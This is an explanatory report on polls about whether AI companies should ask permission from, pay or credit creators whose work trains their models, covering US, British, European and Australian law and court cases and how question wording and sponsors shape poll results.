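# Public opinion on consent and payment for AI training data, and its political future

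## What training data is and why consent for it is disputed

Training data is the text, images, sound and other material that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. The models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learned from enormous collections of web pages, books, news articles, computer code and online posts. Image and music generators learned from pictures and recordings. Most of the people who made this material never gave permission for its use and were not paid for it. Writers, artists, news publishers and record labels have sued AI companies and lobbied governments over this, and pollsters now ask the public whether the companies should have to ask first, or pay. In this report, "training-data grievance" means the complaint that AI companies took people's work or data without consent or payment.

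### How a model learns, and where the copying happens

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the developer uses programs to download public web pages, then adds books, archives and other text it can buy or find. Software cleans the text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the weights encode a great deal about grammar, facts and style.

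Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) explain in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that to train a model, a developer has to download and save each work whole. In most US lawsuits, therefore, nobody seriously disputes the copying, and the parties argue over whether the law excuses it. Whether the finished weights also contain copies is less clear. They mostly hold statistical patterns, but models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word, which developers regard as a bug.

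Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts and ideas. In one of the white paper's examples, MIT researchers gathered about 12,000 papers on making metal oxides and trained software to extract the conditions for each synthesis. Nobody owns the chemical ingredients and methods, but software can only extract them by copying the papers' wording, which is protected by copyright. AI companies make much the same argument about training in general, that it copies expression to get at unprotected facts and ideas. Rights holders reply that a chatbot or an image generator takes the expression too, because good expression is what makes the material worth training on.

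### Three complaints that polls often mix

Copyright complaints belong to whoever owns the work, who often isn't the author. Schneider and colleagues report that several academic publishers have announced lucrative deals with AI companies, with little or nothing going to the people who wrote the articles. A company can therefore have the owner's consent while the writer still feels cheated. Similar disputes arose before AI training. In 2001 the US Supreme Court sided with freelance writers whose newspaper articles had been put into electronic databases without their agreement. The newspaper that lost, the New York Times, is now the best-known plaintiff against OpenAI.

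The personal-data complaint comes from the person the data describes. Copyright does not protect facts such as a home address or a medical history, so that person has to rely on privacy law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for handling personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists six such bases, of which consent is only one. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, began training on the public posts of adult European users by claiming a "legitimate interest" and offering a form for objections. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute.

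Another concern is replacement by AI. An illustrator might lose commissions to an image generator that may have learned from the illustrator's own pictures. The commissions would still be lost if the generator had learned only from licensed pictures, though the illustrator might be a little better off if they received some of the fees. Copyright does not protect a style, and neither copyright nor privacy law is meant to protect jobs.

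Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should pay creators may have any of these in mind, and the remedies differ. MIT's libraries hear from former students who worry that their theses will become training data without consent or compensation. Few theses earn their authors any money, so these former students presumably object more to not being asked than to losing income.

### Permission, payment and exceptions

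Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use material only after its owner agrees. The publisher HarperCollins follows this rule in its deal with Microsoft, which allows training on selected nonfiction titles only if the author agrees, for a payment of a few thousand dollars a book. Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use material unless the owner objects. A newspaper, for example, has to put a machine-readable notice on its website to keep AI companies from mining its articles. The choice of rule determines what happens to the material of owners who never hear about the question, probably most owners of material on the open web.

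Licensing means giving permission to use a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. Owners can license their works individually, as the Associated Press did with OpenAI in 2023, or through a collecting body, an organisation that licenses many people's works at once and shares out the fees. The payments can be tiny. Cambridge University Press offers book authors a 20% royalty if they let their books into its AI corpus. Schneider and colleagues calculate that if a $5 million deal were spread evenly over the roughly 141,000 titles the press published between 2014 and 2024, the royalty would be about $7 per book.

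Two legal rules allow copying without permission. A text and data mining exception in copyright law allows automated copying for analysis, sometimes including AI training. Britain's exception, for example, lets a university researcher copy journal articles that the library subscribes to and search them for patterns, as long as the research is non-commercial. Fair use is an American doctrine that allows some copying, judged case by case. In 2015, a US appeals court let Google scan millions of books because users could search them but see only short snippets.

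Judges decide fair use on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Under the first factor, they look for a "transformative" use, one that does something new with the material. Consent is not a factor, and fair use only matters when the user lacks permission. An American court can therefore find that a company was entitled to copy a work without deciding whether it should, ethically, have asked first, which is what pollsters mostly ask about.

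### What US courts have decided

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on authors' suits against AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found the training "exceedingly" transformative and compared the model to a reader who aspires to write. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's downloading millions of books from pirate websites and keeping them in a central library. This distinction between training on books and acquiring them has shaped much of what followed.

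Anthropic settled a class action over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion. US law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so with more than 482,000 books in the class, Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected arguments that the sum, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, was too small, as Reuters reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The deal pays about $3,000 per book, and owners have claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement compensates owners for piracy, not for training without permission. Alsup's finding that training on books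 was lawful stands, and under his reasoning a company that buys its books and scans them would owe nothing.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, the other June 2025 case, also went against the authors, but Judge Vince Chhabria stressed how limited the ruling was. He accepted that training was transformative but gave most weight to market harm. He wrote that the authors had a "potentially winning argument" that a model trained on their books might flood the market with similar ones, but they had brought no evidence of it. Lawyers call this theory market dilution, and it is the closest copyright law comes to the complaint that AI replaces the people whose work it learned from. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing works. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction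 of the usual time.

The two judges did agree that authors cannot count the lost training fee as market harm. Chhabria reasoned that counting it would be circular, because an owner could always have charged for an unlicensed use, so every such use would cause harm and the fourth factor would always favour the owner. Publishers answer that a real market for training licences now exists and is growing. Opinion polls are not bound by the judges' rule, so their results can include the view that writers deserve the fee.

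The first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the AI company, though in an unusual case. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and a handful of graded passages from court opinions, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short editorial summaries above each opinion. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this use of the headnotes was not fair use. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the opinion of the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS wanted to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

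How far the ruling reaches is disputed. ROSS's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions, so the ruling does not decide anything about ChatGPT. The court's reasoning may still apply to generative systems, though. ROSS had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only the product of training on them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reads the court as having looked past the training step to what the finished product was for. ROSS could also have written its questions from some ten million free judicial opinions, and the judges did not accept convenience as a reason for copying. Groups that speak for authors disagree about the decision. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, stated his conclusion in the title *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while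 Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the decision as a disservice to fair use.

The case most likely to change the law next is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which other news publishers have joined. The plaintiffs together assert rights in 10.8 million works. The judge had not ruled on fair use by the start of November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has told the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. If the judge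 agreed, publishers would have a strong claim to payment when chatbots fetch and reproduce their articles, but a weak one for training.

### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations get a wider exception that owners cannot opt out of. European law on training is therefore roughly an opt-out system, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect owners' reservations.

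Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its copyright law has allowed copying for data analysis, commercial or not, if the purpose is not to enjoy the work as a reader or viewer would. The use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, but owners have no general right to opt out.

Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, and creators fiercely opposed a broader one with an opt-out when the government consulted on it. Australia has neither a mining exception nor fair use, only narrower exceptions for purposes such as study and news reporting. In October 2025 its government ruled out adding a mining exception for AI. The law in both countries comes close to opt-in, but a developer can train somewhere else. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in London, but had to drop its main claim about training because it lacked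 evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The rest of the Getty case depended on whether the model's weights contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability's model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that its models did contain song lyrics, which they could reproduce, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The courts applied different laws to different models, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but developers still have no single answer for Europe on whether a model is itself a copy.

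### Where AI safety legislation comes in

AI safety legislation aims to prevent severe harm from advanced models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or operators losing control of a model. These laws usually require testing, security against theft of the model weights, and reporting of serious incidents. California passed such a law in September 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

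The dispute over training data overlaps with the debate over AI safety because both involve the same few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are defending copyright suits, and safety laws would apply to them as developers. Both subjects also come before the same committees. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who sit on the US Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill in July 2025 to let people sue over the use of their works and data in training without consent. Two months later, they introduced another to have the federal government evaluate advanced AI systems for severe risks. Sometimes one law covers both subjects, as in the EU's AI Act, which sets copyright duties and, for the most powerful models, safety duties. Public anger about training data could therefore win votes for a safety bill, or use up the time and goodwill that the bill needed.

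## What polls find about permission and payment

In early May 2024 the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether AI companies should be allowed to "train their models on the open internet", and added that this "includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Of those asked, 44% would forbid it, 20% would allow it, and 36% had no view. A lobbyist for publishers could truthfully report that Americans oppose such training by more than two to one, leaving out the people with no view. A lobbyist for AI companies could include them and truthfully report that most Americans don't oppose it.

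### How to read a poll

YouGov polls an opt-in panel of people who sign up to answer surveys. For each poll, it picks members who together resemble the country's adults, then weights the answers so that people from under-represented groups count for more and those from over-represented groups for less. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a poll of 1,147 Americans, the weights ranged from about a twentieth of a person to almost seven people. Weighting corrects for the traits the pollster chose, which in the 2024 poll were gender, age, race, education, region and party, but not for whatever makes someone join a survey panel.

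Other pollsters recruit at random. *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources* is based on a panel that Pew Research Center built by drawing home addresses across the country, so nearly every adult had some chance of being selected. This method costs more, and survey researchers generally trust it more.

A self-selected sample is much worse than either. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) counts 11,520 responses to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Only 3% of them backed the government's proposal, an exception that would have let developers train on works unless the owners opted out. TechRadar reported this as the opinion of 3% of the public, but the respondents were not a sample of the public. Writers' unions, music industry groups and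 game developers had campaigned against the proposal for months, and people who answer a consultation on copyright presumably tend to be copyright owners. The number of responses is close to YouGov's, but a larger self-selected sample only gives a more precise measurement of the people who chose to respond.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in who gets sampled. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is 50%. With YouGov's 12,876 respondents, the margin is at most 0.9 points. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same formula gives 2.7 points, but the center reports 3.5 because weighting respondents unevenly gives a sample the precision of a smaller one. The margin grows by the square root of the correction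 for this, called the design effect, which was 1.67. The margin on the gap between two answers can be up to twice as wide as the margin on one of them. The formula assumes a random sample, so for an opt-in panel the margin is more a convention than a guarantee.

YouGov's 24-point gap is too large for any of these corrections to put in doubt. The undecided are a harder problem. They made up 36% of the 12,841 people who answered the question in YouGov's *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024). Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, was −24. That figure is useful for comparing polls, but it doesn't show how many people are undecided. Splits of 12% to 36% and 38% to 62% both give −24, though in the first more than half the country has no opinion.

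Excluding the undecided raises the 44% to 69%, but the undecided may not eventually divide like everyone else, since many Americans weren't sure what the companies were doing. In the same poll, 28% thought AI companies rarely or never had permission to use the material, 22% thought they always or usually did, and half gave some other answer. Some people might approve of training because they believe companies normally have permission, and change their minds if they learned otherwise.

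### Permission

The 2024 question did not mention permission and let respondents choose only between allowing and forbidding training on the open internet. Respondents who would accept licensed training had to guess which answer fit their view. The 44% is therefore probably a better measure of discomfort with what companies do now than of support for an opt-in rule.

In the same month, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls on AI, got a higher figure. 60% of its respondents said that companies should not be able to train freely on public data, and 78% wanted regulations on the use of such data, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Public Citizen also campaigns for strict regulation. "Freely" could mean without asking, without paying or without any limit. The two polls of Americans differ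 by 16 points on what looks like nearly the same question, which suggests that any single percentage is only a rough guide to public opinion.

More recent US figures are even higher, but harder to use. *New Survey Reveals Public Concern Over AI’s Impact on Journalism* (October 2025), from the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the lobby for American radio and television stations, reported that 77% of respondents wanted Congress to pass a law forbidding AI to "steal or reproduce" online news without permission or compensation, and that 59% of all respondents felt strongly about it. The polling firm OnMessage surveyed 1,000 likely voters, according to AVIXA Xchange's *AI, Trust, and the News*. The word "steal" is likely to increase support. The question also combines permission and payment, so people who care about only one of them can still say yes, and it covers only news, whereas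 YouGov asked about the whole open internet.

In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned another American poll. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that protecting copyright was among the country's most bipartisan issues, and more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. This gives some indication of how copyright ranks against a theme politicians often raise, though the sponsor has an obvious interest in the result.

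Pollsters without such an interest seem to have done little polling on the subject since 2024. Public Citizen's April 2026 memo collects about two dozen polls on AI, covering jobs, children, deepfakes, weapons and the powers of the states, but only the AI Policy Institute's poll of May 2024 concerns training data. The memo isn't complete, since it omits the broadcasters' poll. But Public Citizen was gathering evidence of public anger at AI companies and had good reason to include a newer poll on training data if it knew of one.

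By contrast, a February 2026 Freshwater poll for the technology lobby CCIA found that British voters favoured letting models learn from publicly available online content, Advanced Television reported. None of the American questions offered a choice between opt-in and opt-out, which is what lawmakers mostly argue about when they discuss permission.

### Payment

Support for payment looks firmer. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 British adults commissioned by Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 67% said companies should have to pay for what they had used from content creators and 9% said they should not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. About a quarter chose neither answer, a smaller share than in YouGov's American poll on training. Cambridge has a stake in the result because it sells licences to its own books for AI training. But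 even if a neutral question halved the 58-point gap, a clear majority of people with a view would still support payment.

In a February 2024 poll, the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, had 1,800 registered voters read both sides of the argument. They read that publishers regard unauthorised training as infringement and want compensation, while tech companies say that they should be exempt because they only use the content for training, and that payments would hinder the development of AI. After reading this, 57% supported compensating publishers. The Alliance's announcement also says support rose to "nearly two-thirds" after voters had seen the arguments, and it doesn't explain how the two figures are related. The lower figure is safer to quote. Both show majority support even after voters had read the companies' main defence, although the Alliance wrote the summary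 of that defence as well as sponsoring the poll.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, nearly three in four respondents said companies should have to compensate the creators of public data, while 60% said companies should not train on it freely. The same people answered both questions, so the gap of roughly 14 points is more informative than a comparison between separate polls. Some Americans apparently don't object to the training itself as long as the creators are paid.

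Australian focus groups show what such a position might look like in practice. A focus group is a guided discussion among a handful of people, so it can show how people reason but not how many agree. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports on six groups held online in May 2026, in which moderators described several options. All six groups favoured a capped fee modelled on radio, where a station can play a record without asking the musician and pays into a fund that a collecting body shares out. Participants wanted the companies to pay, not taxpayers or users. They saw the fee as a fair compromise and were not especially attached to current copyright law. Under such a scheme, artists give up the right to refuse, which an opt-in rule would protect.

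One man in Sydney said that paying should be "the same as me buying a book". Many people would probably agree, but publishers demand much more. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup asked a company only to buy the books, and a purchase earns the author a royalty on one copy. A licence to train is separate and usually costs more. The poll questions don't specify a price, so a majority for "payment" includes both people who would accept the cover price and people who want a share of the profits.

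The polls also don't settle who should receive the money. Cambridge asked about content creators, and the News/Media Alliance asked about publishers. A respondent who pictures a novelist being paid may not feel strongly about paying a publishing house.

Authors are far more united, as one would expect. Publishers Weekly reported a survey by Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society of 13,574 of its members. They were open to AI training on their work if they had given permission (91%), received fair compensation (96%) and got appropriate credit (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence. The society collects fees for writers, so its members already care about fees, but the survey is useful because it put three of the demands to the same respondents. Payment came out slightly ahead of permission, as in the American data, although a five-point gap doesn't mean much when the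 first three figures are all so high.

### Credit and disclosure

In February 2024, Pew asked 10,133 respondents whether programs like ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on. Of these, 54% said yes, 14% said no, and about a third were unsure. Pew then described seven things an AI program might produce, and support for credit was higher in every case. This suggests that many of the unsure respondents had trouble picturing what the general question meant.

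Support for giving credit was highest, at 75% with 6% against, when a program repeated a journalist's work nearly word for word. For an image in the style of a living artist, or text in the style of a living author, 67% wanted credit. The figure was 65% for an author who died many years ago, so concern for the author's income can't explain much of the support. When the program summarised information about the US population, 60% still wanted it to give a source.

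Of all these, copyright law would clearly cover only the journalist's sentences, but respondents barely made that distinction. They seem to have applied something closer to the rule schools teach, that people should say where their material came from. The demand for credit also concerns a model's output. A chatbot that fetches a web page can name it, but a model answering from its weights usually can't identify which of the billions of pages it learned from shaped a given sentence, so developers can only partly meet this demand.

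Disclosure gets the most support of all, but pollsters nearly always ask whether companies should say that a machine made or decided something, when the relevant question here is whether they should say what material it learned from. In YouGov's *Trust or trepidation*, based on a survey at the turn of 2025, 86% of Britons thought it important to state when someone has used generative AI, and at least 75% agreed in each of the 15 markets. When YouGov asked 2,014 British adults about journalism in February 2026, 79% supported disclosure for AI-made graphics, 71% for article summaries, 60% for generating ideas and 49% for checking errors. In the United States, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported in August 2026 that 76% or 77% wanted employers, companies and schools to say when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about customers,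 and fewer than 6% disagreed.

Labels on AI-written articles don't show whose articles the model learned from. Creators care about disclosure of training material because their other demands depend on it. In the British authors' survey, 77% of writers did not know whether an AI company had used their work, and a writer who doesn't know can neither refuse nor ask for payment. Pollsters could easily ask the general public whether companies should publish lists of their training material. I'd guess a large majority would say yes, but the polls on labels are not evidence for that.

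The table lists the clearest poll on each demand. The "for" column shows the share of respondents who sided with creators or the public.

| Demand | Poll | Asked of | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the open internet | YouGov, May 2024 | US adults | 44% | 20% | +24 |
| Companies pay for content they used | Cambridge poll, via InPublishing | British adults | 67% | 9% | +58 |
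| Programs credit their sources | Pew Research Center, February 2024 | US adults | 54% | 14% | +40 |
| Organisations say when AI evaluates people | Rutgers, August 2026 | Americans | 76–77% | under 6% | above +70 |

The polls differ in country, year and wording, so the exact order is uncertain. The burden each rule would impose may explain the two ends of the table. A fifth of Americans opposed forbidding training on the open internet, which would stop the industry's current practice. Hardly anyone opposed requiring a notice that AI has graded an essay, which would cost almost nothing. Burden doesn't explain the middle, where more people opposed crediting sources (14%) than paying for content (9%), although credit sounds like the easier demand to meet.

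### Personal data

When pollsters ask about personal data, they rarely mention training. They ask instead whether people worry about privacy, and people do. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 69% of Americans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 6% expected it to help. The net score of −63 was the worst of 13 areas, but the researchers had asked about seven of those areas a few months earlier and warn against reading the list as a single ranking. The creative arts, one of those seven, scored −21.

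Results were similar in Australia, where Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults in January 2026. Of these, 72% were concerned about copyright issues from AI training, and 82% about data privacy breaches and surveillance. The firm also asked about ten general issues without mentioning AI. Digital privacy ranked first, with 87% calling it important, and 79% said the same of companies collecting personal data.

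So privacy is the more widespread worry, but it is doubtful that the worry is about training. Participants in the May 2026 focus groups talked about thieves taking medical records and selling them to insurers, who would then raise premiums. Someone with that fear wants better security and may never have thought about whether Meta trains a model on old holiday posts. A poll in which 69% are alarmed about privacy therefore doesn't show how many people think platforms should ask before training on what users wrote.

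The Australian research has one finding on consent, from June 2026 discussions about monitoring at work. Participants thought an employer should need workers' consent to monitor them with AI, but did not think consent was enough, because a worker who must agree or lose the job isn't choosing freely. "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent," one said. The same objection might apply to a social network whose users must accept new terms or leave, although the moderators didn't ask about that. If people reason this way about platforms, an opt-in box would satisfy fewer of them than the polls on permission suggest.

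### Gaps and trends

Nearly all the findings above come from the United States, Britain and Australia. English, Posthofen and colleagues, writing for YouGov, drew on 2025 surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, including Canada and eight members of the European Union, but the surveys did not ask about training data. In every country, a majority supported effective regulation of AI even if it slows development, from 55% in Romania to 78% in Great Britain. These people may have been thinking about jobs, deepfakes or children, so the figures don't measure support for paying authors. The surveys did not cover Japan or India. Japanese law lets companies train AI on almost anything, so a poll there could show whether people who live under such a rule mind it.

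The 44% from May 2024 and the broadcasters' 77% from October 2025 do not show an upward trend, because the two polls asked different questions about different subjects and used different kinds of samples.

YouGov has twice asked people in Great Britain under what circumstances AI companies should be allowed to "scrape" content from publishers and artists, which it explains as extracting the material automatically to teach models to create similar content. *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024) had 5,406 respondents in October 2024, and *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026) had 9,816 in March 2026. These two polls are the best evidence of how opinion has changed, though other polls are a better guide to the level of support. The most common answer drew 44% both times, and no answer's share changed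 by more than four points. With samples this large, shifts of three or four points are probably more than chance, but they are small for more than sixteen months.

That period included the government's consultation and the creators' campaign against its proposal. Either the campaign changed few minds among the general public, or it changed them only temporarily, and two readings aren't enough to tell which. My guess is the first, because most people had no reason to follow a dispute about copyright exceptions.

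Opinion on AI can move much faster. Annenberg researchers asked largely the same Americans the same question about data centres twice in 2026, and opposition to building one nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. In Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. These are different questions in a different country, so the contrast with Britain is only suggestive. Still, if general anger at AI automatically carried over to training data, British answers on scraping would probably have moved more than they did.

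## How question wording and poll sponsors change the answer

British opinion on scraping has barely moved, yet two interest groups have published British polls that seem to contradict each other. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reported net support of 14 points for letting AI models learn from public online content. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's poll found net support of 58 points for making companies pay.

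### Two British polls

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby, wants Britain to loosen its copyright rules to allow AI training. The polling firm Freshwater Strategy ran its survey. CCIA's announcement paraphrases the question, which was about publicly available content "such as websites, blogs, news articles, forums, and images". The announcement gives the net figure but not the percentages for and against.

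Both results can be true because someone can think that a model should be allowed to learn from public web pages and that its developer owes the writers money. If the two samples describe the same public, some people almost certainly think both. If *u* percent of Freshwater's respondents had no view, a net of +14 means that 57 − *u*/2 percent were in favour. In the Cambridge poll, 33% did not back payment. Even if all of them favoured learning, at least 24 − *u*/2 percent of the public must favour both. If a quarter had no view, that is about 12% of the public. The real overlap is probably much larger, since it would be odd if accepting training made people oppose payment.

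The question, as the announcement describes it, doesn't support CCIA's conclusion that voters would back copyright reform that enables AI training. Some respondents who would let models learn from blogs and news articles may have assumed that the companies would pay for the material.

Net support was +14 overall but +37 among AI users, and 68% of voters said they used AI assistants. If those are the same people, the remaining third must have been opposed by about 35 points (0.68 × 37 − 0.32 × 35 ≈ 14). CCIA expects opinion to move its way as more people use AI. That may happen, but people who already liked AI were probably quicker to start using it, so new users may not come to share their views.

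### A poll and six focus groups in Australia

The two Australian findings are harder to reconcile because both concern the same law, which comes close to opt-in for training inside Australia. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which speaks for record labels, commissioned RedBridge Group to poll 1,524 adults from 8 to 10 October 2026. According to ARIA's *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*, 78% would keep the permission requirement "even if some AI companies chose not to train their models in Australia", and 9% would change the law. The split was the same when RedBridge asked whether a company claiming national security should still need permission. When it asked simply whether creators should have the right to decide about AI training on their work, 74% said yes and 12% said no.

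By contrast, the 34 people in Talbot Mills Research's May 2026 focus groups preferred the capped, radio-style fee, which would abolish the rule that 78% of RedBridge's respondents wanted to keep.

The difference probably comes mostly from the options people were given. According to ARIA, RedBridge's respondents chose between keeping the permission rule and dropping it. Someone who mainly wants musicians to be paid would keep the rule, because dropping it would get musicians nothing. Talbot Mills's participants could choose a fee. The published findings don't show whether the moderators told them that artists would lose the right to refuse. Hearing that might have made participants somewhat less enthusiastic.

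The two findings agree on investment. Talbot Mills found "no particular appetite" for softening copyright law to attract investment. A few participants worried about losing it, but many thought the rules would make no difference, and some mentioned Google's behaviour over paying for news. They were probably thinking of 2021, when Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law on such payments and then stayed.

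By the June groups, at least half the participants had heard that companies train on creative work without permission or payment, and they spoke about it more sharply. They still wanted creators to be paid, but they saw problems with doing it. One asked whether creators would get "like, one cent" when a model draws on hundreds of thousands of sources, and another wondered who could enforce anything against offshore companies. A one-line survey question gives people no chance to consider these difficulties, so polls on "payment" measure support for the principle rather than for a specific scheme.

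A version of the compromise is already in politics. *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), published by IMPF, a body for independent music publishers, objected in July to a scheme that it said some in the AI sector were promoting. As the letter describes it, a permit would let certain companies train in Australia on copyright works from around the world, and a fund would provide some compensation for Australian creatives. The permit would cover a British songwriter's music, but the fund would pay the songwriter nothing. Pollsters would probably get very different answers if they described such a scheme as "a fund for Australian artists" than if they described it as "a permit to use the world's music without asking".

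### Learn, use, scrape and steal

"Learn" is the ordinary technical word, as in machine learning, so CCIA may not have chosen it for effect. But it also describes what people do when they read, which requires no permission. Rights holders reject the comparison. Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes the law professor Jane Ginsburg, who points out that nobody would call an art student an infringer for sketching a Velázquez in private, whereas AI systems make copies on a massive scale. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed over much the same analogy.

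The Cambridge poll, as InPublishing reported it, concerned making companies pay for what they "have used". This phrase is milder than "steal", which appears only in a comment by Cambridge's managing director, but it still implies that the companies already owe money. Most people believe that anyone who has used something should pay for it, so some of the 58-point margin probably reflects that general belief and has little to do with AI.

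YouGov explained "scrape", which is fairer than leaving people to guess, but the words "similar content" in its explanation bring in the idea of competition with the artist. That competition is the strongest part of the creators' case, and CCIA's description doesn't mention it.

"Steal" is the most leading word, because anyone who accepts it has already accepted that the act is wrong. The American broadcasters put it in their question. RedBridge doesn't seem to have used it, but Australians may have had it in mind anyway. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, recalled the prime minister saying in July that anything less than the artist's control was theft.

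### Public and copyrighted material

Nearly everything on CCIA's list of public content is also under copyright. A blog post belongs to its writer from the moment it is written, even if it is free to read. But a respondent could easily take "public" to mean that nobody owns the material, rather than that anyone can see it.

When YouGov reminded Americans in 2024 that the open internet includes copyrighted data, net support for allowing training on it was −24. CCIA asked about much the same material and found net support of +14. The phrase about copyright probably had some effect, but it can't explain the whole 38-point gap, because the polls also differ in country, date, verb and sample.

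Calling data "public" did not win majority support for training on it in two surveys whose questions also mentioned a missing permission or limit. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey that asked 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". About 90% were against. "Informed consent" is a phrase from medical ethics, and few people will say they are happy to do without it. The sample is small, but the margin of error at 90% is only about four points. When the AI Policy Institute asked about training "freely" on public data, 60% were against.

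### Costs and who bears them

Herd said that the AI industry "has made its best arguments" and that Australians had rejected them all. But RedBridge's questions didn't present those arguments at their strongest. The national security question, for example, described a company "claiming" national security as a reason. People might answer differently if a defence official made the case.

The question on investment included a drawback that matters only to people who want AI companies to train in Australia, who made up 33% of the sample. ARIA published separate results for this group. The figures for everyone else can be calculated from those results and the totals, assuming that ARIA used the same two questions throughout.

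| Group | Creators should decide | Keep the permission rule, even if some companies train elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI training in Australia (33%) | 82% | 71% |
| Everyone else (67%, calculated) | 70% | 81% |
| All respondents | 74% | 78% |

Supporters of training in Australia were 11 points less likely to back the permission rule, with its stated cost of lost investment, than the creators' right to decide. Everyone else was 11 points more likely to back it, perhaps because some of them saw AI companies staying away as a benefit. The overall result barely moved, partly because these shifts offset each other. The two questions differ in other ways too, so the stated cost may not fully explain the shifts. The 71% is the better guide to how well the permission rule holds up against lost investment, and it is still a large majority.

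Even that cost was vague, with no mention of jobs or dollar amounts. Many of Talbot Mills's participants found a similar idea abstract when moderators described training that takes place offshore while Australian owners get nothing, and they struggled to separate where training happens from who bears the cost. People answering an online survey in a few seconds presumably gave the issue less thought than these participants did.

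CCIA asked about the possible costs of regulation. A majority of its respondents said it would be concerning if Britain regulated AI more than other countries, potentially slowing innovation and driving companies or investment abroad. Respondents did not have to give anything up to agree. They could be concerned about lost investment and still want the permission rule, as most Australians did when they had to choose. CCIA also reported that 69% of AI users feared being at a disadvantage if the tools were no longer available, and it called that loss a real risk of stricter British rules. But British copyright law already comes close to requiring opt-in for commercial training, and the tools are on sale there.

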